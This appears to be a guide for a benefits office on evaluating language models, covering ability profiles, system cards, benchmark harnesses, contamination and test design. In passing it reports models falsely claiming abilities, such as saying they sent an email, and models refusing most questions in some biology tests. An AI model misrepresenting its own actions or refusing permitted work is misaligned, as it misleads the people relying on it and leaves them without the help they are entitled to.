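5. The tester compares the two profiles. For a more accurate forecast, the tester trains a small program, called an assessor, on the ratings and the model's past successes and failures, and has it predict the result on each new question.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities. A model has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail, because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would suggest that it should succeed, since the model averages 2.25 and the task only 1.25. The model's average is raised by its level 4 in the third ability, but the task needs only level 1 there, so the extra levels don't help.

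The profile also shows that either the model would need more of the second ability or the task would have to require less of it. If that ability is logical reasoning, for example, the office could split the case into simpler questions.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well assessors built on demand ratings predicted the results of 15 language models on individual questions. They compared these with two kinds of assessor that worked from the wording of the questions. One used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the other was a language model with extra training for the purpose. The assessors built on demand ratings predicted better, and their advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had not seen in training. This result is relevant to an office whose work no benchmark covers, although the unfamiliar material still consisted of benchmark questions,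 which are tidier than a client's file.

The profiles look plausible in other ways. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, as Li found with obscure facts. Models that reason before answering were stronger in logic, mathematics and understanding people.

### Compensating strengths and bottlenecks

Few workplaces have a set of typical tasks ready to rate. Prunty and colleagues, supported by the consultancy Accenture, therefore rate only the benchmark questions and ask employees which abilities matter in their jobs.

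They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the demands of each of 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. They started with their own list of 18 abilities, which differs from Zhou's. They dropped two because the raters did not agree on them, and merged the other 16 into eight because many of the demands tended to occur together.

For each ability that an item requires, the model has a margin:

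m = c − D

Here D is the demand level and c is the logarithm of the model's capability, so each step up in D multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. A positive margin means the model has more than enough of the ability. The values of c are unknown at first, so a statistical procedure finds the ones that best account for the model's right and wrong answers, with a range of uncertainty for each.

An item that needs several abilities produces several margins, and the researchers had to decide how to combine them. Sometimes a strength can make up for a weakness, as when someone with a poor memory for appointments keeps a careful plan. In other cases the weakest ability limits the result, so someone with excellent spatial reasoning can't drive if they have never learned to work the pedals.

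Prunty and colleagues use one formula that covers both:

z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τm))

The chance of success is σ(z), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The constant α sets the general level. As τ approaches 0, the formula approaches a plain average of the margins, so strengths fully compensate for weaknesses. As τ grows, the formula approaches the smallest margin. They used τ = 1.

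Imagine that the benefits office wants a model to plan the next month for a client who has to renew her benefits, appeal a decision and report a new job. The task demands level 2 in language, 2 in factual knowledge and 3 in planning. The model's levels are 4, 5 and 1, so its margins are 2, 3 and −2. With α set to 0, its chances are:

| Model | Strengths compensate (average margin) | Weakest ability decides (smallest margin) | In between (τ = 1) |
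| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it is | 73% | 12% | 28% |
| Language raised by 2 | 84% | 12% | 29% |
| Planning raised by 2 | 84% | 50% | 72% |

If strengths compensate for weaknesses, as an average assumes, the office has a usable assistant, and better language would help as much as better planning. If the weakest ability is a bottleneck, the model will fail seven times in eight, and better language won't help. The bottleneck seems more realistic for this task, since a well-written plan is worthless if it schedules the appeal after its deadline. A letter that explains a decision may fit the average better, because clear writing can make up for a clumsy order.

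The evidence for choosing τ = 1 is limited. The researchers simulated answers from 20 artificial systems with known abilities and checked whether the procedure could recover those abilities. At τ = 1, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the plain average, and the worst-measured ability was estimated more accurately than at any other setting. But they generated the answers with the same rule they used to analyse them, so the test shows only that the procedure works if τ = 1 is right. They leave testing whether real tasks behave that way to later work.

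### What 410 employees said they need

The other half of the method is a questionnaire. Prunty and colleagues surveyed people in six areas of work, ranging from warehouses to customer service, and kept the 410 of 539 responses that passed their quality checks. Most respondents came through an online recruitment service, and some through companies that took part in the study. Each person picked the five most important of 18 activities in their job. For each activity, they then designed a "robot helper" by choosing its five most essential abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

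People in very different jobs gave similar answers. Problem solving and decision making came at or near the top in every area. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most points for nearly every activity. The answers differed lower down the list, where understanding emotions, for example, got more weight in sales and hospitality.

The points become weights in a suitability score. In the version that the researchers used, it comes to

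log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. This is another point at which strengths can compensate for weaknesses, and a user of the method can change the setting to penalise weak abilities more heavily.

A single organisation can run the same survey on its own staff. One company surveyed 35 employees and found that communicating and researching were its most promising uses of AI. The researchers also interviewed staff about particular duties. A senior customer service employee rated the abilities needed to inform customers about their rights and to help them with applications, which are similar to the duties of a caseworker at the benefits office.

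### Results for six systems

The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Their profiles had much the same shape.

| Ability | Average level of the six systems | Items that require it | Right answers on those items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 99% | 59.0% |
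| Social cognition | 4.08 | 42% | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 50% | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 94% | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 92% | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 36% | 45.8% |

The systems were strong on facts, language and social understanding, but weak on planning and on reasoning about objects and their uses. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out in planning, where it scored 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best, Gemini 3 Flash.

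Matching these profiles to jobs made little difference to the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 activities, Gemini 3 Flash came second, and the other four scored lower and close together. The order changed much only for social activities. For building rapport, GPT-4o mini moved to the top of the lower four.

An office that had picked one of these six by overall score would therefore have made the same choice. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to a core of abilities that almost every activity needs. The breadth of the categories may also explain it. "Problem solving" covers both a warehouse's late delivery and a family's benefits appeal, and averaging over such different work could easily hide cases where a lower-ranked model would do better.

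### Where the profiles are weak

The rest of the method depends on ratings made by language models. Zhou and colleagues report that such ratings agree well with human ones. In the workplace study, the rank correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 for the abilities the researchers kept. Even for the abilities with the weakest correlations, the two raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. But few items rate above 3, so a difference of one level is large.

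Gemini 3 Flash was also a rater as well as one of the six systems. Prunty and colleagues answer the general worry about circularity by noting that a rater only applies a guide written by people and does not grade answers. This is a fair reply, but both raters could still misjudge what a task demands of an AI in the same way. The guides describe what people need, and an AI may reach the same result in a different way. The researchers give the example of programming, where people rely on planning but a model may succeed by recognising patterns.

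The abilities are also hard to tell apart, because difficult items tend to demand many of them at once. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the items that require factual knowledge and 56.8% of those that require instrumental reasoning, and these are largely the same items. Yet the estimated levels are 5.59 for factual knowledge and 1.22 for instrumental reasoning. The difference comes from how success varied with the demand ratings and from the procedure's assumption about bottlenecks, so a mistake in either could change the estimates a lot. An office shouldn't reject a model because of a low estimate for instrumental reasoning without trying it on a few tasks that need it.

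The test has few very hard items. After the merging, none of the 19,535 items reached level 5 on any ability, and no ability had more than 7% of its items at level 4. The average level for factual knowledge, 5.59, is therefore an estimate that lies above the level of any item in the test. Such a test shows less about where a model fails as the model gets stronger, and the leading models are now stronger than any of these six. Most of the items are also text questions, so the test includes little work with images, software tools or long projects.

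A more basic limit of a suitability score is that it doesn't include the level of ability a task requires. Suppose employees give language and planning equal weight for an activity. A model at level 5 in language and level 2 in planning scores 3.5, and a model at levels 4 and 2 scores 3.0, so the first is rated more suitable. But both will probably fail if the work demands planning at level 4, and both will probably manage if it demands only level 1. The scores are the same in either case because the employees rated how important planning is, not how much of it the work takes, and planning might be the most important part of a very easy job.

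An actual forecast would require rating the work itself on the same scale as the benchmark items. Prunty and colleagues say that asking a large workforce to rate every task would be impractical, but the benefits office has a narrower job. It could have a language model use the guides to rate a hundred past queries, and ask two caseworkers to rate thirty of them as a check.

Ability isn't the only thing that decides whether a model succeeds. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, also measure propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. More ability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a model should take the 50% chance, which is worth $15 on average. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes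 for the $500, even if both can do the sum. The chance of success therefore has a limit on each side:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lowest and highest levels that suit the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and A scales the peak to 1. One of the four tendencies in the study is answering beyond what one knows, which is the habit behind many of the wrong guesses in the benefits office. Abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, so the gain may be smaller for models in ordinary use.

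Prunty and colleagues accept most of these limits. They present the scores as a way to decide what to try first, and write that the scores "do not replace piloting", meaning a trial on real work. They compare the method to an aptitude test, which can shorten a list of job applicants but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period. Based on their results, the benefits office could have cut six candidates to two. It would have had no good reason to choose among the other four, whose scores overlapped. It also still wouldn't have known whether even Gemini 3.1 Pro could plan a client's month without missing the appeal deadline.

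## What providers publish and what it can show

Before the benefits office runs any tests, it can read what the provider publishes about a model. While at Google in 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard description of a model's performance, intended uses and limits. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish system cards, which are much longer and also describe the safeguards around the model. A launch announcement is advertising, but it can contain a lot of data. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has forty rows of results in nine groups, with footnotes on how the company ran the tests.

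Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers tests of software engineering, mathematics, professional work, healthcare and use of several languages, among other areas. But much of a system card concerns whether the model is safe to release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's card for that model under headings such as biological threats, cyber threats, AI self-improvement and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his guide to Anthropic's latest card, has similar headings. Mowshowitz skips what he finds unsurprising, so the cards contain more than his headings suggest.

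Providers tend to say little about what their models can't do. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists as known limitations a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, along with hallucinations and occasional slowness, which nearly every language model has.

### Reading a card for gaps

Even a brief statement can tell the office what to test.

| What the provider states | Gap it can reveal | What it leaves open | Test to run |
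| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cutoff | Rules that changed later | How well the model knows the year before that date, and whether it still gives old rules | Ask about changes on both sides of the cutoff |
| Languages | A language the provider neither lists nor tests | Whether the model recalls local facts in that language | Ask the same local questions in English and Spanish |
| Benchmark results by domain | A domain where the model trails its rivals | Whether the domain includes the office's work | Try real cases of the kinds the benchmarks omit |
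| Factuality results | A habit of guessing | How often the model guesses on the office's topics | Ask questions with known answers; count errors and abstentions separately |
| Stated limits | Kinds of task the provider has seen fail | How often they fail, and on which cases | Turn each limit into a few cases from the office's work |
| Excluded uses and safeguards | Work the model will refuse | Whether it also refuses harmless requests nearby | Submit ordinary requests that touch on the excluded subject |

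The label on a result can mislead. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% (lower is better). In the same announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its abilities in one test. The benchmark scores differ by almost exactly that ratio, so the benchmark probably measures the same kind of claim, such as saying it has sent an email when it can't send one. If so, the result shouldn't reassure an office worried about invented deadlines, because it doesn't measure how often Astra gets a deadline wrong.

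Sometimes a provider publishes enough to separate gaps from slips. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been slips, equally likely on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). Most of the failures were evidently on tasks that Sol fails repeatedly, which indicates a gap. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it had few such tasks. If a provider publishes only the score for four attempts, readers can't tell gaps from slips, and the model looks better than it will to someone who runs each task once.

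### From a published score to the office's own work

Suppose the office wants Astra to enter clients' renewals on the state's website. The closest of OpenAI's forty rows is OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6%. A manager might conclude that it would complete about 73 of every 100 renewals, but only by assuming that:

- the score is the share of tasks the model finished;
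- the office will run the model as OpenAI did;
- renewals are about as hard for the model as the test tasks;
- the model had not seen the test tasks in training;
- the benchmark grades the results correctly;
- OpenAI did not choose this result because it looked good.

OpenAI labels the figure a "partial score", which rules out the first assumption, because a half-finished task gets some credit. A model that finished 40 tasks in 100 and got about 54% of the way through each of the other 60 would score the same as one that finished nearly 73 and got nowhere with the rest. A half-finished renewal may be worth nothing to a client whose benefits stop at the end of the month.

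The test tasks also come from a subset that works without internet access, so they may include none of the logins, time limits and changing pages found on the state's website.

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort (how much reasoning the model does before it acts). It ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because ChatGPT has different instructions and tools. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum effort "to get an upper bound" but tests safety at the lowest settings, because most people use those. An upper bound is the right figure for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, but the office needs to know how well the model will do at the settings it intends to pay for, where it may do considerably worse.

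Astra's extra safety checks could also interrupt the work. In ChatGPT, a check may pause a task for the user to review, whereas a task run through the programming interface stops. An office that built its own renewal tool would have to find out how often its tasks stop this way and whether that leaves forms half filled in.

The table still helps the office choose a model to try. Astra did better than Sol on OSWorld (72.6% against 65.7%) and on AutomationBench, another test of professional tasks (41.4% against 18.1%), so the office would have good reason to try Astra first. It could then give the model past renewals on a practice copy of the website, at its usual settings, and count only those the model finishes correctly.

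### The same model at 70% and 100%

How a tester runs a model can change its score more than a new version does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

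The setups differ in their harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's report on the previous version, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes both harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

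| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% (about $26,000) | 98.6% (about $17,000) |
| High | 54.8% (about $41,000) | 99.9% (about $19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% (about $48,000) | 98.4% (about $19,000) |

With the standard harness, reducing effort from maximum to medium lowered the model's score by 24 points and nearly doubled the cost because the model needed more moves. With the adapter, effort made hardly any difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none.

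OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly because the official harness lacked the two features. The Decoder explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between models fair.

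ARC Prize's rule makes sense for ranking models, but a deployer needs the result whose setup is closest to its own. If the office's software sends each step to the model as a new request with a few notes, the 70.3% score is the better guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra keeps track of a long task. If the software preserves the model's reasoning, the adapter's score is more relevant. Both scores come from games, so the practical step for the office is to ask whoever builds its software what the model remembers between steps.

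Scores from different test setups can easily end up side by side. OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote explaining that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. Sol had used the standard one. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol, but of 55 points rather than 92. ARC Prize's own results page lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, without noting the setup.

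The adapter's scores also show little of the later progress. They rose from 99.9% to 100% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the standard score rose by 7.6 points. A benchmark can't show whether a new version is better once a model scores close to the maximum.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all gave ARC-AGI results in their model cards in 2025. A shared benchmark makes cards easier to compare if the setups match, but often they don't. For OSWorld, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. For BenchCAD, OpenAI used Claude scores that reflect three test changes described in Anthropic's card. A buyer who compares two providers' documents may therefore find different numbers for the same model on what looks like the same test.

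### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or answers. OpenAI considered this possibility for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but material about these flaws was already public, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious Chrome browser flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

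Leaked answers may not explain the whole 61-point drop. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI notes that some may not permit the required kind of attack, in which case no model could score 100%. A limit on the number of turns also held Sol to 5.5%, while a run that hit fewer limits scored 11.5%. The comparison still gives a strong reason not to rely on a perfect score from an old public test.

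A provider can also train a model on the public part of a benchmark and report its score on a hidden part. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had trained the model on both the public training questions and the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the series. It had first mentioned only the training questions. All the reported scores came from a separate set that was not used in training, so the model had not seen the answers. But it had been trained on puzzles of the same kind, and a high score after such training is weaker evidence of how well a model does work it has not been trained on.

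Some benchmarks are themselves flawed. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks and publishes a verdict on each. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its October reviews Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and Epoch AI may not have chosen them to be typical. A deployer who sees an unfamiliar benchmark in a card can check whether Epoch AI has published a verdict on it, though the absence of a verdict doesn't imply approval.

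The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent failures that come from errors in the answer key. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and that a model is always marked wrong on those questions. A model that is truly right on 60 questions in 100 will lose three of them to the faulty key and appear to fail 43, so about 7% of its apparent failures are false. A model that is truly right on 96 will lose 4.8 and appear to fail 8.8, so more than half are false. Anyone who studies a leading model's mistakes to find its gaps has to check the answer key first.

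### Empty cells and missing subjects

OpenAI's table includes tests on which Astra scored below its rivals. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, for example, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But several rows come from internal benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun, and the table is selective because it reports the best result at any effort setting. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from high effort, while maximum effort gave 98.6%.

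An empty cell can have several causes. In three tests of biology and medicinal chemistry, OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused to answer most of the questions. For a drug company this may be the most important result in the table, since refusal makes a model as unhelpful as inability would. Other cells are empty without explanation, so the reader can't tell whether the model refused, did badly or wasn't tested.

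Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are configurations of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In two of OpenAI's rows, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos available to organisations that apply. A security firm with ordinary access could therefore buy Fable based on a score that Fable's safeguards would prevent it from reaching.

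For the benefits office, the most serious omission is public benefits. None of the forty row labels mentions that subject, law or a language other than English. The announcement's only evidence about legal work is praise, without a score, from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Astra may still be good at benefits questions, but the office would have to get its evidence elsewhere. Outsiders sometimes provide such evidence, as Vals AI did with its SNAP benchmark.

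Published results can also change after launch. On September 22, about three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results in the system card because it had misconfigured the tests. An office that had copied the original figures into a purchasing report would have been relying on withdrawn numbers. A buyer can check for such corrections in a few minutes by recording the card's date and reviewing its list of changes before signing a contract.

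### How much providers disclose

Most evidence about the quality of disclosure comes from counting what documents contain. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024. The researchers have since revised the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't show that every company became more secretive.

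The index measures how open companies are about their models, how they build them, and what happens after release. A high score therefore does not indicate that a model has few gaps, or that its provider has described the gaps relevant to a particular office. It does suggest that the provider is more likely to answer a question.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their sample was the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, but only 21.2% came with a policy on acceptable uses.

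The developer's identity predicted how thoroughly a model was documented much better than the model's popularity, which wasn't predictive. Meta and Google, for example, used more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Model cards that discussed safety often contained only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing a test or the failures observed. Developers also rarely stated in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so a buyer can't easily tell when two models may share weaknesses.

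Chae and colleagues measured documentation depth by counting keywords, so a long list of generic warnings can score as high as a precise account of a failure. They were also looking for safety information, so a card could contain every field they propose and still not mention that the model is poor at Spanish or at combining several rules.

Many more cards have no useful content about risk at all. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, analysed a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face:

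| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks or limits | 64,116 | 14% |
| With substantive risk information in it | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With risk content not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Most of the empty sections still contained the template's request to fill them in. In a similar snapshot from October 2022, 322 of 32,111 cards (1.0%) had unique risk content, so the share had fallen as the number of cards grew.

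These figures provide little evidence about the large commercial providers, because Hugging Face hosts huge numbers of experiments and slightly altered copies whose makers may never have expected anyone to rely on them. The figures do matter to an office that wants to save money by downloading a model someone has adapted for legal or Spanish text. The original developer may have documented the model well, but the adaptation could have changed what it knows and can do.

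Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers described with harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as model limitations, safety issues and bias, which account for more than half of the recorded harms. They gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which depend on what people do with a model. Another problem that arises in use is that people may give up right answers after seeing wrong suggestions, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did. A developer who tests only the model won't find this problem.

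### What European law requires

In the European Union, some organisations are entitled to more than the public documents. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and include at least the items listed in Annex XII of the Act:

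- the tasks the provider intends the model for, and the kinds of system a company can build it into;
- the acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the types of input and output, and their maximum size;
- the tools, instructions and software needed to build the model into a system;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected them, where applicable.

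The annex doesn't list benchmark scores, hallucination rates, results by language or known failures, so a provider could cover every item on it without revealing any gaps. The general duty to explain limitations goes further, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be, and it lets providers protect trade secrets.

Providers owe this duty to companies that build systems. If Nava sold its benefits chatbot in Europe, it could ask the model's provider for this information. A European benefits office that only used the finished chatbot would have to get what it needed from Nava through their contract. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption covers many models of the kind that Chae and colleagues found to be unevenly documented.

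The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, which marks the items that builders should receive and those reserved for the authorities. Signatories also agree to supply further information that a builder needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

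As of December 2026, the duty applies to every general-purpose model that has entered the EU market since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Chae and colleagues point out that the EU and California also require disclosure of safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The public could learn from these disclosures that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, but is unlikely to learn which benefits rules the model gets wrong.

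### Could providers say more?

Providers have a reasonable case for not trying to list every gap. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, and its provider can't foresee everything they will do with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations, accepts that such uses are hard to predict. It also warns that small changes to an application can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. If Anthropic published a score for SNAP questions, that score might not hold for an office that had added its own manual and instructions.

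Detail can also mislead. The 99.9% and 7.8% scores on ARC-AGI-3 were both accurate, but readers drew a false comparison from them. OpenAI removed a chart from Astra's system card to reduce confusion. A long list of known failures might make users overconfident if they assumed the model could do everything not on the list.

Some details, such as exactly which attacks get past a model's safeguards, could help people misuse the model. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators could keep some test materials confidential for this reason.

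Deployers can reply that providers already hold results that would help, and wouldn't need to forecast every use. These results include scores by language, the number of wrong answers and abstentions behind an accuracy figure, and scores at the effort settings most customers use. Publishing them would take a provider some work once, and could save thousands of deployers from each having to find the same gap. Information about gaps is also much less open to misuse in most ordinary subjects. For example, it's hard to see how someone could do harm by knowing that a model often miscalculates self-employment deductions.

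The risk of misleading readers is mostly a reason to publish more about how a test was run. ARC Prize's table gives both harnesses, each effort setting and the cost, so a reader who sees all of it is unlikely to misunderstand the 99.9% figure. The providers' stronger argument is that they can't anticipate a particular office's documents, instructions and clients when they write a card. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly considers laboratory tests valuable but incomplete without tests in the setting where people will use the system.

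An office writing to a provider should ask about things the provider is likely to know: how the cutoff varies by subject, how the model did in Spanish, how often it was wrong when it could have abstained, and which settings produced the published scores. If the provider doesn't answer, the office can flag the missing information as a potential risk to check, as Piorkowski and colleagues do with missing documents about training data. The provider has probably never tested whether the model knows how Missouri counts the 274 days before it removes unused benefits, so there is no point in asking. The office could test that itself in a few minutes.

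## Building a test from the deployer's own work

Checking how a model answers one question about Missouri's card rules takes a few minutes. To find out whether the model can do the whole job, the benefits office needs a representative set of cases and a standard for judging the answers.

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who used language models for open-ended work such as answering medical questions and generating stories. About 61% said they often started with automatic scores, but some found that no score fitted their problem. One asked how anybody would measure an empathetic reaction. The researchers usually fell back on reading the outputs, often five to ten per prompt, and judging whether they seemed good enough. They knew this method was weak. One remarked that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another.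 To find rare behaviour, one had got her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

Ten of the thirteen were PhD students, and all had experience of evaluating outputs, so an office with no such staff may well do less. The makers of specialised models don't always do much more. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 models for biology and medicine. About 31% came with no test of robustness, which is whether a model still performs well when its inputs change. A third relied on similar results across several datasets, and only about 10% used data from an outside site.

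### Tests with the wrong mix of cases

A test is unrepresentative if its mix of cases differs from the mix in real use and nobody corrects for the difference. Suppose the office divides its queries into four subgroups, called slices, and reports results for each separately. Caseworkers who write test questions from memory might write the same number for each slice, since difficult cases are memorable. Someone in a hurry might copy questions from the office's website, where most are about income.

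| Slice | Model's pass rate | Share of real queries | Share of the caseworkers' test | Share of the website test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income and eligibility | 95% | 60% | 25% | 90% |
| Office procedures | 70% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Recent rule changes | 60% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Immigrants' eligibility | 50% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Overall pass rate | | 83% | 69% | 92.5% |

The same model passes 69%, 83% or 92.5% of cases, depending on who chose them. The website test is the most misleading because it contains no cases from the two slices where the model is weakest.

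The office can still use the caseworkers' test if it weights the results afterwards:

pass rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the pass rate in a slice and w is that slice's share of real queries. With the shares in the table, the formula gives 83%. It can't correct the website test, which has no pass rate for the last two slices.

### Choosing the cases

Before collecting cases, the office should break the work into tasks and list the skills and facts each one requires. Ability profiles can suggest skills to include, but the caseworkers will know more about the facts.

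| Task | Facts it needs | Skills it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a client whether a pay rise affects her benefits | Income limits, deductions, who counts as part of a household | Ask for missing details; combine several rules |
| Explain what to do after a missed interview | The local office's procedure and phone number | Find the right page of the manual; admit it when the manual is silent |
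| Draft a letter about an appeal | The decision, the reason for it and the deadline | Put the deadline where the client will see it; write plainly in English or Spanish |

The office can then draw queries at random from the past year's records, so that common kinds of query appear about as often as in practice. A full year is better than a recent week because renewals and rule changes may cluster in certain weeks.

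Staff should remove names and case numbers but keep the spelling mistakes, irrelevant remarks and missing details. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes tasks that freelancers assembled and reviewers checked for complete instructions and proper anonymity. The office should copy the anonymity check but not the completeness check, because clients often forget to mention how large a pay rise was, and the test should show whether the system asks.

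Real work also comes with material that isn't needed. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark with tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, each task comes with files and applications, many of them irrelevant. The office could give the system a client's whole folder instead of only the document that contains the answer.

A random sample will miss most of the rare cases. If one query in 500 comes from a family about to miss an appeal deadline, a sample of 100 queries will probably contain none. The office has to add such cases, for example from complaints and lost appeals, and should label them so they don't distort the overall pass rate.

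Some of the added cases should be requests that the system ought to refuse or pass to a person. A test without them favours a system that answers everything. Xian and colleagues suggest listing in advance the situations that matter most for a task. Their sample list, for a pharmacy chatbot that handles non-prescription medicines, has nine items, including conversations of up to 12 turns, harmful drug combinations, missing patient information, typing errors and drugs that don't exist. The chatbot has to refuse requests for prescription drugs, and may refuse to continue if a patient won't give enough information.

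The list is an illustration, and Xian and colleagues did not build the chatbot. But it translates easily to other work:

| Sample case for the benefits office | Reason for including it | What the system should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I got a raise, do I lose my stamps?" | Common, with a detail missing | Ask how much she earns now and who lives with her |
| "missed my intervew tuesday what now" | Common, local and misspelled | Give the office's own procedure |
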